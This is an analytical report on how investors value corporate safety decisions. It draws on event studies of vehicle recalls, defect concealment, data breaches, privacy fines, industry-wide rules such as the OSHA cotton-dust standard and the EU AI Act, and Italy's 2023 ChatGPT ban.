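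A company can profit from delaying a recall even if it has no rivals. Mao, Dong and Lee, in *Before It's Too Late*, modeled a company that discovers a defect partway through a product's life. Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 cars of a model each year for five years, earning $4,000 on each, and that a recall cuts the model's later sales by 5%. After one year, it finds a defect that costs $50 a car to repair. Recalling the cars at once costs $5 million in repairs and $80 million in lost profit. If the company waits until production ends, it has no sales of the model left to lose, and repairing all 500,000 cars costs $25 million. The delay saves $60 million, not counting injuries.

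If the repair costs $400 instead, an immediate recall costs $120 million and a late one $200 million, so the company should act now. If it finds the $50 defect only after four years, waiting saves just $15 million because most of the sales have already happened. *Before It's Too Late* likewise finds that delay is tempting when the company notices the defect early, publicity about a recall hurts sales badly, and the profit on a car is high relative to the repair cost. *Product Recall Delay and Product Cycle* found that only recalls early in a model's life significantly affected later sales, which fits the example.

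Mao and colleagues also found that a company willing to delay puts less effort into investigating. It puts in even less when the defect is more likely to require a recall, because it gains little from an answer it doesn't intend to act on. Any study that measures delay from the date a company learned of a defect will therefore make a company that avoided finding out look prompt.

Financing gives managers another motive to delay recalls. Xie (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing*, found that carmakers with long-term debt about to mature delayed large safety recalls until they had refinanced it. The companies had issued the debt years earlier, so its due date shouldn't depend on the defect, and NHTSA did not time its investigations around that date. Of the evidence on delay, this is perhaps the clearest sign that managers expect investors to react badly to recalls and act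 on that expectation, though the investors here are lenders rather than shareholders.

### When publicity encourages concealment

Some companies go beyond waiting and hide what they know. Toyota knew in 2007 that some of its cars could accelerate without warning but did not tell NHTSA, and in 2014 it paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge. General Motors knew about a faulty ignition switch as early as 2004 but waited until 2014 to recall 2.6 million cars, although the repair cost 57 cents a car. By August 2015 investigators had linked the switch to 124 deaths.

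Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang (2020), in *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects*, asked whether publicizing investigations makes carmakers more likely to hide possible defects. The American regulator announces an investigation when it opens one, while the British regulator does so only if it finds a defect. In their model, a carmaker receives an uncertain warning of a defect and decides whether to report it, knowing that a report may lead to an investigation. In the United States, customers hear about the investigation and some stop buying.

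The next table applies their equations to the values they estimated for Toyota's acceleration defect, assuming the carmaker thinks the defect is 80% likely to exist. It shows the expected cost in dollars for each car the company would normally sell.

| Expected cost per car | US, report | US, conceal | UK, report | UK, conceal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales lost during an announced investigation | 25 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
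| Recall and compensation after an investigation | 56 | 44 | 60 | 45 |
| Lawsuits if the regulator never investigates | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Penalty for concealment | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 81 | 70 | 60 | 66 |

The $25 in lost sales is why concealing a defect costs a carmaker less than reporting it in the United States but more in Britain. The expected penalty for concealment is small because the regulator has to notice the defect on its own and then discover that the company knew, and the model assumes only a 20% chance of that second step. The American carmaker would prefer to report only if that chance rose to about 57%.

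In Cho and colleagues' model, British companies also conceal some defects that do moderate harm. Confidential investigations usually leave society better off overall, but the expected harm to consumers is often slightly higher because people keep buying cars that may be dangerous. The result also depends on customers treating a suspected defect as certain. If they judged the odds correctly, American companies would stop concealing defects once the expected harm reached $165 a car, rather than $227.

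This is close to the signalling problem in the share market. Investors and customers both see that something has happened and assume the worst, so a company that expects this keeps quiet. Cho and colleagues suggest color-coding investigations by how likely a defect is, speeding them up, and keeping either the first phase or the most serious cases confidential. Clearer information would help investors too. But if the regulator keeps an investigation secret from customers, shareholders don't hear about it either, and the share price falls later, in one larger drop.

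### The manager who finds the defect first

In the earlier example of a $50 billion carmaker whose engineers find faulty brakes before anyone is hurt, a recall costs shareholders $1.5 billion, and exposure would cost them $4 billion. The managers consider waiting a month in the hope that a rival will announce a recall first. If there is a 30% chance of that, and followers lose 0.67 percentage points less of their market value than leaders, waiting saves about $100 million on average. But exposure would add $2.5 billion to the loss, so waiting benefits shareholders only if the chance of exposure during that month is below 4%.

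This calculation probably still overstates the benefit of delay, because it leaves out the people who might be hurt in the meantime and treats the leader's penalty as permanent. If the penalty fades within six weeks, long-term shareholders gain nothing from waiting, and the only people who benefit are those who sell shares or are paid based on the share price during those weeks. Delay also makes the eventual recall less effective. Drexel University's *Automotive Recall Decision Making* reports that owners bring in fewer cars after a slow recall, and that carmakers can lower their total costs by acting sooner.

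An early announcement works best if the repair is ready. Kumar and colleagues found that companies did worse when a long time passed between notifying the regulator and telling owners that a remedy was available. Verghese, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Time of the Essence?* that prompt notice of the remedy raised the share of cars repaired. A manager who has found a dangerous defect but has no replacement part must therefore choose between warning owners now and waiting until the part is ready. If the brakes are faulty, it is sensible to warn owners immediately, even though the repair will then look slow.

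### What a deadline changes

A reporting deadline limits how long a company can wait for a rival to go first. American carmakers must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists. Makers of consumer products generally have 24 hours once they have information that reasonably suggests a dangerous defect.

A deadline also makes early action a weaker sign of serious defects. In the earlier example, only companies with serious defects acted at once, so investors cut each company's market value by $150 million. If every company must act at once and 80% of defects are minor, the average cost is $62 million, and investors who know nothing else cut each company's value by that amount. However, companies with minor defects must spend $40 million on a recall when waiting would have cost them $20 million.

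Companies still decide how hard to look for defects, though. If the reporting deadline runs from when a carmaker "determines" that a defect exists, the carmaker has a reason to put off the determination, and Mao and colleagues' results suggest that the companies most tempted to delay will investigate least. A deadline that ran from when complaints or warranty claims passed a set number would be harder to delay. The carmakers in Cho and colleagues' paper already have a legal duty to report, but some conceal defects anyway because the expected penalty is too small. Regulators therefore need their own source of information. A 2000 law requires carmakers to send NHTSA data on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and complaints, but even that may not be enough if nobody has time to read it. NHTSA decided against investigating General Motors' ignition switch in 2007 and again in 2010, when its defects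 office had 57 employees for about 35,000 complaints a year. How well a deadline for reporting incidents at AI labs worked would also depend on what event it ran from and who checked.

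## Judging the reaction to safety spending by technology companies

An early product recall responds to a known defect, but technology companies also spend on safety without any particular defect in mind, for example by hiring people to look for hackers and fake accounts. They seldom announce such spending on its own, so most of the evidence concerns what happens when security fails.

### Facebook's results of July 2018

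The best-known case of investors apparently punishing safety spending is Facebook, now Meta. On July 25, 2018, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that "we're investing so much in security that it will significantly impact our profitability", according to the transcript of Facebook's *Second Quarter 2018 Results Conference Call* (2018). The next day its shares fell 19%, erasing $119.4 billion of market value. This was the largest one-day loss for any American company at the time, according to Bloomberg News' *Facebook's US$120B Thursday loss worst single-day wipeout in U.S. history* (2018).

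But investors had also learned that evening that sales and user growth had fallen short of analysts' forecasts. David Wehner, the chief financial officer, said that revenue growth, then 42% a year, would drop by a high single-digit number of percentage points in each of the next two quarters, which would bring it to roughly 26%. He attributed this partly to exchange rates, the promotion of features such as Stories that earned less from advertising, and new privacy choices for users. He also expected the operating margin, which is operating profit as a share of revenue, to fall from 44% to the mid-30s over several years.

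The warning about security was only partly new. Zuckerberg said he had given it on earlier calls, and Facebook left its forecast for 2018 spending unchanged. The forecast for the operating margin was new, but Wehner gave several reasons besides security for rising costs, including product development, virtual reality, marketing and buying content.

If the margin falls from 44% to 35%, profit on the same revenue falls by 20%. That alone could explain the 19% fall in the share price if investors had expected the margin to stay at 44%. The revenue forecast could also explain it, if investors concluded that Facebook would end up about a fifth smaller than they had thought. Facebook did not publish how much of the decline in the margin came from security, so a quarter is only a guess. On that guess, the spending would have cost shareholders about 5% of the company's value, or $32 billion, if investors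 had expected none of the decline, and $16 billion if they had already expected half of it. Security could explain the entire fall in the share price only if it accounted for nearly all of the lower margin, investors had not expected the margin to fall, and the revenue forecast made no difference.

Earnings announcements are a poor test of how investors value precaution because they combine so much news. Managers also choose how to explain the results, and a company that has missed its targets would probably rather talk about security than weak demand. Zuckerberg said that Facebook could have offset the security spending by cutting investment in new products but had decided not to, so shareholders were also reacting to that decision. Expectations had also been high. The fall only returned the shares to their early May level, according to an Associated Press report carried by CBS News, so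 they had risen by almost a quarter in the less than three months before it.

Minute-by-minute prices might help separate the reactions to some of this news, since Zuckerberg spoke about security well before Wehner gave his forecasts. The shares were down 23% at one point that evening as the company warned about revenue growth, according to Axios' *Facebook says privacy, security updates are hitting its business* (2018). A researcher could check how much of that fall came before Wehner spoke.

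### What a data breach costs shareholders

Security failures give researchers many more events to study. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kim and colleagues, 2020) examined attacks in which outsiders stole personal information from American companies. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) used a larger and more recent sample of news reports about all kinds of cyberattacks. Two other studies are *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) and *HACKED* (Akyildirim, Conlon and colleagues, 2023), which covers many countries and includes privacy violations.

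| Study | Events | Average abnormal return | Over a longer period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kamiya and colleagues | 165, from 2005 to 2017 | −0.84% over 3 days | −1.10% over 11 days |
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | 776, from 2012 to 2022 | −0.30% over 3 days | −0.39% over 11 days and −0.19% over 21 days (neither significant) |
| Maréchal and colleagues | 167, from 2012 to 2022 | −0.74% over 3 days | About zero over 11 days |
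| Akyildirim and colleagues | 1,716, from 2011 to 2022 | −0.25% the next day | Reversed in about two weeks |

The average loss is small, and it isn't clear whether it lasts. In the sample of 776 attacks, the standard error over 21 days is about 0.33 percentage points, so the data are consistent with either a full recovery or a permanent loss of 0.8%. In the study by Maréchal and colleagues, a rise in the shares before the incidents offset the later fall, and the shares did not recover afterwards.

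Even the short-term loss may be less certain than it looks. In a subsample of 126 incidents, Maréchal and colleagues found an average fall of 0.84%, which was 2.6 times its standard error in an ordinary test. That ratio dropped to 2.1 when they allowed for correlation between companies, and to 1.2, which is not statistically significant, when they also allowed for the extra volatility that an incident causes.

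The type of data seems to matter. Kamiya and colleagues found that shares in companies that lost financial information, such as card or social security numbers, fell by 1.09% over three days, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.23% for other companies. The difference between the two groups was significant only after they controlled for company characteristics. Maréchal and colleagues found a loss of about 1.3% for data breaches and no clear effect for ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment.

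It is harder to tell whether investors punish negligence, because none of these studies measures how careless the company had been. Kamiya and colleagues came closest, finding that companies whose boards explicitly monitored risk lost four percentage points less than others, but the estimate is only weakly significant. They also found larger losses when a company had been attacked twice within a year. In the sample of 776, first attacks led to larger losses, 0.79% compared with 0.14% for later ones. *HACKED* reports larger losses for repeated events in its abstract, but suggests in its introduction that first-time victims are more exposed.

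Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali also found that companies with strong privacy policies lost about 1.5 percentage points more than others when attackers got in. This resembles the finding that recalls hurt the sales of highly rated carmakers most. Good policies can still benefit shareholders by making breaches rarer. If a breach costs a careful company 1.5% of its value and a careless one 0.5%, the careful company loses less on average as long as its breaches are less than a third as common.

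Like the recall studies, this research finds that shareholders lose more than the direct cost. Kamiya and colleagues had cost figures for 21 attacks, in which shareholders lost $24.2 billion and the companies paid about $1.2 billion for repairs, legal claims and penalties. The ratio of 20 to one is much too high because they included only attacks that were followed by a fall in the share price, either at once or after later news. Even if attacks had no effect, about half of the companies' share prices would fall over any three days. With ordinary daily noise of 1.5% to 2% and the average company size in the study, shareholders in those companies would lose an average of $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion per company, compared with the reported average of $1.15 billion.

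A fairer comparison uses the average loss in market value across all attacks, including those after which shares rose. That average was $495 million in an earlier version of the study, *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018). The 21 companies with known costs paid an average of $57 million, so the loss in market value was closer to nine times the cost. Some of the loss beyond these costs probably reflects lost customers, since sales growth was about three percentage points lower in the years after an attack that exposed financial data.

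### Whether a fine is just a price

If investors barely react when a company is caught misusing data, its managers may treat the fine as a cost of doing business. Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023), in *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, argue that this happens. They studied 31 fines of at least €450,000 that European regulators imposed on listed companies under the EU's privacy law between 2020 and 2022. Only three were followed by a significant fall in the share price over 11 days. Companies' abnormal returns were about four percentage points higher for each additional fine. Méndez-Suárez and colleagues concluded that for repeat offenders "a fine is a price". The phrase comes from a 2000 paper by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini about daycare centers, where more parents picked up their children late after the centers began fining them for it.

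The data don't support the claim that investors are indifferent. The estimated price reaction to a typical fine in the sample has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, far too large to detect the 1–2% loss found in other studies of corporate misconduct. The average reaction across all 31 fines, calculated from the reported results, is −2.1%, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The true effect could therefore be zero or more than twice the loss found in those other studies.

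The three significant results are not convincing either. One is an 8.9% fall for Google's parent company around a €5 million fine in March 2020, when markets were crashing because of the pandemic. A fine of that size can't have cost shareholders tens of billions of dollars. Another is a 10.8% fall for Equifax, a credit-reporting company, after a €1 million fine. The third is a 13.4% fall for Amazon around a €746 million fine that the study dates to February 2022, although Amazon had disclosed it in July 2021.

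The result for repeat offenders depends heavily on Meta, the only company with more than two fines. Meta's average abnormal return was about +1.2%, mostly because of a single 10.3% rise in September 2022. The study also counts fines over the whole three years, so it treats Meta as a repeat offender from its first fine, when investors could not have known about the next three. It is doubtful how many of the cases concern AI. British Airways, for example, paid its fine because hackers had stolen customers' data.

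Meta may well have treated the fines as a cost of doing business. Its four fines came to €912 million, about a fifth of the profit it made in one quarter of 2018. But to show that it did, researchers would have to compare the fines with what Meta earned from the conduct, and check whether the conduct stopped. Investors may also have expected the fines.

### Announcements about responsible AI

There appear to be no event studies of responsible-AI announcements, such as a promise of outside testing or a new safety team. The closest study is *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026), which covers 526 announcements about AI of any kind between 2015 and 2024. Shares fell by an average of 0.18% over three days. Mentioning European rules such as the AI Act made no significant difference, but a company can mention a law in a press release without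 spending anything on safety.

Some indirect evidence suggests that investors value openness about security. Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Gordon, Loeb and Sohail, which found that 1,641 companies that voluntarily disclosed information about their security were worth more than 19,266 that did not. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation* (2025) found that companies whose senior managers paid more attention to responsible AI produced more patents, and more influential ones. Both findings may simply reflect that better-run companies do more of everything.

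The evidence on AI incidents is also thin. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21%, which is worse than Facebook's fall in 2018, but it covers just five companies. If two of them had lost half their value for unrelated reasons and the other three hadn't moved, the average loss would have been 20%. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) links an 8% fall in Amazon's shares in October 2018 to news that the company had scrapped a recruiting algorithm that discriminated against women. The S&P 500 fell by more than 5% over the same two days, so a share with a β of 1.5 would have fallen by about 8% without any news about the company.

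Researchers can now do better studies because they have databases of AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched such incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to investors and found that the disclosures covered only half of the incidents. It suggests linking the incidents to fines, lawsuits and share prices next.

Investors' reactions to voluntary safety measures will remain difficult to study because most of these measures cost little relative to the company's market value. When the American retailer Target announced in December 2013 that hackers had stolen its customers' data, it also announced $100 million of security improvements, about 0.25% of its market value. Even if investors had considered all of that money wasted, a researcher would need about 500 announcements of the same relative size to detect the effect reliably, assuming daily noise of 2% in share prices.

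### When prevention pays

A company that cares only about profit should pay for a safety measure if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > c

where p₀ is the chance of a failure without the measure, p₁ the chance with it, L the loss to shareholders if the failure happens, and c the cost of the measure. For Target, c was $100 million. The next table shows how much the improvements would have had to reduce the chance of such an attack, over their useful life, to be worth buying beforehand. The loss figures come from the 2018 paper by Kamiya and colleagues.

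| What managers count as the loss | Size | Reduction needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct costs, such as settlements | $292 million | 34 percentage points |
| Fall in market value on the day of the announcement | $890 million | 11 percentage points |
| Fall in operating profit over the next year | $1.59 billion | 6 percentage points |

Managers would probably have turned the improvements down if they looked only at the legal and repair bills, but might have bought them if they also considered the effect on customers. Both of the larger figures are imprecise, since a 2.2% fall in one company's shares on one day could be mostly noise, and Target's profit may have dropped partly for other reasons.

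Managers may also go wrong by planning for a typical incident. Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Romanosky of more than 12,000 cyber incidents. The median cost was $170,000, about as much as a typical company spent on computer security in a year, but the average was $6 million. A manager who expects the median loss would pay at most $17,000 to remove a 10% chance of an incident, while one who uses the average would pay up to $600,000. Most managers who chose the smaller budget would never regret it, because few of their companies would suffer one of the rare attacks that account for most of the average.

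Companies' behaviour after an attack suggests that many had spent too little. In the model by Kamiya and colleagues, a company that already understood its risks, and could still afford its plans, would treat a successful attack as bad luck and carry on as before. But the boards of attacked companies became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor risk explicitly, relative to those of similar companies that had not been attacked, and bonuses became a smaller part of their chief executives' pay. Either these boards had underestimated the risk, or the attack frightened them into overestimating it.

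## Reading the reaction to a rule that binds a whole industry

In the brake-sensor example, a carmaker that had already fitted the sensor could gain from the rule because only its rivals' costs would rise. A company that has to pay to comply can also gain if its costs rise much less than its rivals' do.

### How a costly rule can raise profits

Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and Steven Salop and David Scheffman worked out the idea in the early 1980s. Suppose two companies, A and B, sell the same product, and each unit costs them $40 to make. Together they sell Q million units a year at a price, in dollars, of

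P = 100 − Q

Each company picks the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. If a is A's cost per unit and b is B's, A sells

q = (100 − 2a + b) / 3

million units. Its margin on each unit is also q dollars, so its profit is q² million dollars. Swapping a and b gives the figures for B.

| | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | $60 | $400 million | $400 million |
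| Rule costs each company $6 a unit | $64 | $324 million | $324 million |
| Rule costs A $2 a unit and B $10 | $64 | $484 million | $196 million |

A rule that costs both companies $6 a unit reduces their profits by 19%. If it instead costs A $2 and B $10, the product sells for the same price as when both pay $6, but A's profit rises by 21% while B's falls by 51%. In this model, A gains whenever the rule costs B more than twice as much per unit as it costs A. If the two companies started with the same market value and investors expected the change to last, an event study that averaged their returns would report a loss of 15%. That average would be correct, but it wouldn't show that A gained and so has a reason to lobby for the rule.

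A rule can also help every company by limiting output. If neither company may sell more than 15 million units, the price rises to $70 and each earns $450 million, 12.5% more than before. The limit helps because competition had led them to sell more than was best for their combined profit.

Limiting a wasteful race works in a similar way. Suppose two AI labs compete for a market that will yield $40 billion in profit before development costs, and each lab's share of the market equals its share of total development spending. Each does best by spending $10 billion when the other does the same, so they split the market and keep $10 billion each. If only one lab cuts its spending to $6 billion, it wins 37.5% of the market and keeps $9 billion. If a rule limits both labs to $6 billion, they still split the market and keep $14 billion each. Investors should therefore lower their valuation of a lab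 that slows down alone and raise their valuation of both labs when a rule slows them equally.

That conclusion depends on how much of the race is waste. If slower development shrank the market to less than $32 billion, both labs would be worse off under the rule. They could also lose customers to a third lab that the rule did not cover, such as one in another country.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. Economists usually trace the theory to a 1971 paper by George Stigler. Lancieri's *AI regulation* applies this kind of political analysis to AI and examines how companies and countries can use regulation to protect their own interests.

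*Predation through Regulation* (Bartel and Thomas, 1985) describes two ways a rule can favor some companies over others. First, compliance may cost some companies more per unit. A $1 million monitoring system adds $10 per unit for a company that sells 100,000 units a year, but 10 cents per unit for one that sells 10 million. Second, the regulator may treat companies differently, for example by holding new factories to a tighter pollution standard than old ones.

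Bartel and Thomas looked for such effects in American manufacturing between 1974 and 1978, when companies faced new rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency. They concluded that large, unionized companies in the North and Midwest gained at the expense of small, nonunion companies in the South and West. But they compared whole industries, so they had to infer the transfer between companies from how regulation affected industries with larger plants or more union members. They also used fines as a stand-in for the cost of OSHA's rules, because data on the actual cost were scarce.

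Their study used profits and wages rather than share prices. Unions can claim part of a company's gain as higher pay, so a share price may understate how much a rule has helped the company and its workers together.

A rise in a large company's shares does not prove capture. Bartel and Thomas count regulation as predatory only if competitors lose, the favored company gains, and consumers lose. Share prices can provide evidence of the first two. In the two-company example, the rule that favors A costs the companies a combined $120 million a year and buyers another $152 million. If it prevents more than $272 million of harm a year, it is a good rule, even though A earns an extra $84 million from it. Bartel and Thomas acknowledged that their own case was incomplete because they had not weighed the benefits of the rules against the costs.

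A fall in share prices is also a poor measure of what a rule costs society, because some of the shareholders' loss may be a gain to customers. Ellison and Mullin found indirect evidence that much of the market value drug companies lost during the debate over President Clinton's health care plan reflected an expected transfer to customers.

### Packaging rules after the Tylenol poisonings

In the autumn of 1982 someone put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller made by Johnson & Johnson, in shops around Chicago. By October 5 the company had recalled all Tylenol products nationwide, worth $100 million, according to HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020). Two weeks after the first deaths, the House of Representatives held a hearing on whether nonprescription medicines should have tamper-resistant packaging. No federal standard existed, but strict rules soon followed.

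The Tylenol poisonings involved one company's product, while the packaging rules that followed applied to the whole industry. Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain (1992), in *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices*, used the time between the two events to separate their effects. Johnson & Johnson lost about 29% of its value, or $2.31 billion. Shares in other drug companies did not fall around the poisonings, but did fall around the proceedings on packaging. Across 28 companies, the losses averaged $310 million each and totaled $8.68 billion, nearly four times Johnson & Johnson's loss.

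The timing is good evidence that investors were reacting to more than the poisonings, but the size of the loss is hard to explain by the cost of packaging. At a discount rate of 8%, losing $310 million equals paying $24.8 million a year forever. If a seal cost 3 cents and the companies could pass none of that on to buyers, each would have to sell about 830 million packages a year to lose that much. Across the 28 companies, that is about 100 packages a year for every person in the United States.

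Investors may have feared copycat poisonings, weaker demand for capsules or further regulation. The packaging rules could have been a sign of a stricter regulator, much as dangerous side effects were before the 1962 drug law. Unrelated news during the same weeks could also have pushed down all 28 companies' shares.

The average also doesn't show whether any company gained. A drugmaker that already used sealed packaging, or sold only prescription drugs, should have lost less than one that sold mainly loose capsules. Comparing them would better test what packaging cost, because it would remove much of the effect of news that affected all drug companies.

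### The cotton-dust standard

Cotton dust can cause byssinosis, a lung disease, in textile workers. OSHA tightened its limit on the dust in 1978. The new standard took effect in 1980, and the Supreme Court upheld it in June 1981. Two event studies of the standard reached opposite conclusions.

Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick found in 1982 that OSHA's cotton dust regulation had raised share prices. *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (Feroz, Haag and Raab, 1995) describes their study as using monthly returns for fourteen textile companies over twelve months. Both cotton companies and makers of man-made fiber did better than expected. This would fit the theory of raising rivals' costs if the surviving companies could charge more while smaller ones struggled to comply.

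*The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards* (Hughes, Magat and Ricks, 1986) used daily returns around seventeen events in the standard's development. No single event moved share prices significantly. Taken together, the returns suggested that investors expected the standard to hurt the industry or leave it unaffected. The best estimate was a 23% fall in the value of cotton companies, and larger companies had no advantage over smaller ones.

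Both results are less precise than they sound. Suppose a portfolio of textile shares has daily noise of 1%. Over a year of 250 trading days, the standard error is 16 percentage points, so a study of annual returns could show a gain even if the true effect was a loss of 23%. With five-day windows around seventeen events, the standard error of the total is about 9 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5% to one of 41%. If the loss was spread evenly, each event moved prices by 1.4%, well below the noise in a single five-day window. The approach of Hughes and colleagues is therefore better, but its usefulness depends on whether they chose the right dates.

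Investors may have overestimated the cost. According to Viscusi's *Cotton dust regulation*, the standard protected workers about as well as expected and cost much less than OSHA had anticipated, though it was still expensive relative to the benefits. Feroz and colleagues found that surviving companies used their assets more efficiently after 1981, and suggest that the standard pushed companies to buy modern machinery. But many companies left the industry between 1974 and 1991, and the weakest were probably the most likely to leave. Growing import competition gave the others another reason to modernize.

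Large companies were also more efficient than small ones in their data, which fits the idea that regulation favors size. This result doesn't contradict the finding by Hughes and colleagues, because large companies could have been more efficient for other reasons, and investors in the 1970s did not know how cheaply companies would eventually meet the standard. Researchers can judge investors' forecast only by checking, years later, what companies actually spent.

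### Companies too young to have a share price

Listed companies are often the ones best able to afford to comply with a rule. Young companies that can't afford to may never grow large enough to list, so their losses don't appear in an event study. Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), may be an example. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), a report from the Spanish research center Funcas, says that American investors made 13% fewer venture-capital deals in the EU after the law, though the effect later eased.

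Venture capital funds young private companies, so a drop in deals could mean that investors expected compliance costs to hurt start-ups most. It could also mean that they expected companies of any size to profit less from personal data. Established companies would face less competition only in the first case, and the drop in deals alone doesn't show that they gained. If they did gain, an event study limited to listed companies could make the law look good for the industry because it would miss the start-ups that never got funding.

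### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, the Italian data protection authority found that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. OpenAI restored the service on April 28, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The ban applied to one company's product, but it affected every Italian business that used ChatGPT. Investors usually anticipate regulation, which makes its effect on stock prices hard to measure, but this ban surprised them.

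*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares Italian companies that were more and less exposed to Italy's ban on ChatGPT. The exposed companies were in the information industry or in professional, scientific and technical services, where employees do many tasks that ChatGPT can help with. Their shares lagged other Italian shares by 1.5% over three days and by 5.5% over the whole ban.

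Because exposed companies might have done badly everywhere that month, Bertomeu and colleagues matched 228 Italian companies with 228 companies of similar size and profitability in the same broad industries elsewhere in the EU or in Britain. They then calculated

effect = (exposed − other, in Italy) − (exposed − other, elsewhere)

Outside Italy, exposed companies outperformed the others by 4.7 percentage points. The estimated effect of −8.7 points therefore implies that exposed companies in Italy lagged other Italian companies by 4.0 points. More than half of the widely quoted 9% is a gain that exposed Italian companies missed, and that figure rests on the assumption that they would have shared in the gain without the ban.

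The exposed companies and their matches may not have been similar enough for a fair comparison. The information industry includes telephone companies as well as software makers, so matching within it could pair one with the other. The calculation also gives more weight to companies with higher market values, so a few large ones may drive the result. The paper's ordinary robust standard errors don't fully account for companies whose share prices move together. Bertomeu and colleagues did check that exposed companies hadn't also fallen behind in August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's debt. But one comparison date is far fewer than the 199 that Cohn and colleagues recommend for tests of this type.

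The size of the effect also raises doubts. If a company's profits are constant and investors discount them at 8% a year, one month's profit is 0.7% of its value. So even an exposed company that earned nothing during the four-week ban should have lost less than 1% of its value. A loss of several percent makes sense only if investors expected restrictions to last or return. Bertomeu and colleagues found no clear recovery in the two months after OpenAI restored the service, and they suggest that the ban had damaged confidence in the future of AI-exposed companies. That is possible, but a fall unrelated to the ban would not have reversed when the ban ended either.

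Evidence from programmers suggests that the direct disruption was limited. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found mixed effects on programmers' output. According to Bertomeu and colleagues, an earlier version found that coding activity recovered within a few days and that Italians searched more for ways around the block. But employees of listed companies might have found it harder to use such workarounds on company networks.

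The ban may have favored established companies. By the same calculation, small companies lagged large ones by 7.1% and young companies lagged old ones by 6.8%. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that ChatGPT had been helping small and young companies catch up, and that the ban protected their larger competitors. But the Italian market as a whole did not move significantly, so the figures don't show that large companies gained in absolute terms.

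All of these companies were users of AI, so the 9% doesn't measure how much a restriction would cost an AI lab. OpenAI had no listed shares, and Italy was a small part of its market. If the estimate is roughly right, restricting a lab's product can hurt its customers, and the lab's own share price would mostly not reflect that loss. The 9% comes only from the 2023 working paper. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), reports that the ban made forecasts less accurate and widened the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares.

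### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, sorts AI systems by risk and sets stricter requirements for riskier ones. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a paper published by the International Monetary Fund, examines how share prices reacted to the proposal. Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring of AI workers earned higher returns around the proposal. The effect was stronger for companies with experience complying with rules, and for AI in the Act's high-risk category.

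The paper explains this with "jurisdictional capital", meaning the knowledge a company gains by operating under European regulation. A company that already has lawyers, records and procedures suited to the EU can adapt to a new law at a lower cost than a competitor starting from nothing. In the two-company example, A would have this advantage.

The paper also found that such companies later earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their competitors had a smaller presence there. This finding doesn't rely on share prices, and it is consistent with compliance giving them an advantage. Size, lobbying and sales abroad did not explain the effect on returns. But companies that were both established in Europe and hiring AI workers may have been gaining customers there anyway.

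The results compare companies with one another and don't show whether the proposal raised anyone's market value. The difference would be two percentage points if prepared companies lost 1% and unprepared ones lost 3%, or if prepared companies gained 1% and unprepared ones lost 1%. Only the second case would give prepared companies a reason to welcome the law.

The difference could also be a false positive, like the one Cohn and colleagues found for the day of a lunar eclipse. Even a result that passed their check would be weak evidence about today's AI labs, because the proposal came nineteen months before ChatGPT launched and legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later.

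Companies unaffected by the EU AI Act are hard to find. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis which found that 47% of the companies that mention the Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. The Foundation treats this as evidence of a Brussels effect, in which companies elsewhere adapt to European rules. A researcher who used American companies as an unaffected comparison group would therefore probably understate the Act's effect, although a company can mention a law without complying with it.

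Keil and colleagues found that mentioning the Act in an AI announcement made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that the Act was harmless. Investors already knew about the Act, so a mention in a press release gave them little new information about the Act's cost. The test may also have been too imprecise. If 50 of the announcements mentioned the rules and daily noise was 1.5%, the test could reliably detect only effects of about one percentage point or more.

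The EU's decision to delay parts of the Act would be a more useful test. Funcas argues that announcing strict rules and then delaying them undermines the EU's credibility without solving its competitiveness problems. A delay should help unprepared companies more than prepared ones. If the prepared companies' shares had fallen on news of the delay, that would be much stronger evidence that the law was worth something to them than a smaller loss on the day it was proposed.

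### Regulation that investors fear in advance

The threat of regulation lowers expected profits and may also raise the return that investors demand. Kris Shen's *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes between "AI Starters", which are beginning to use or invest in AI, and "AI Elites", which have done so for some time. In Shen's theory, Starters care mostly about new opportunities, while Elites have more to lose from regulation. Shen measured a company's exposure by how often executives and analysts used AI terms on its earnings calls, and used company size to separate the effects on the two groups.

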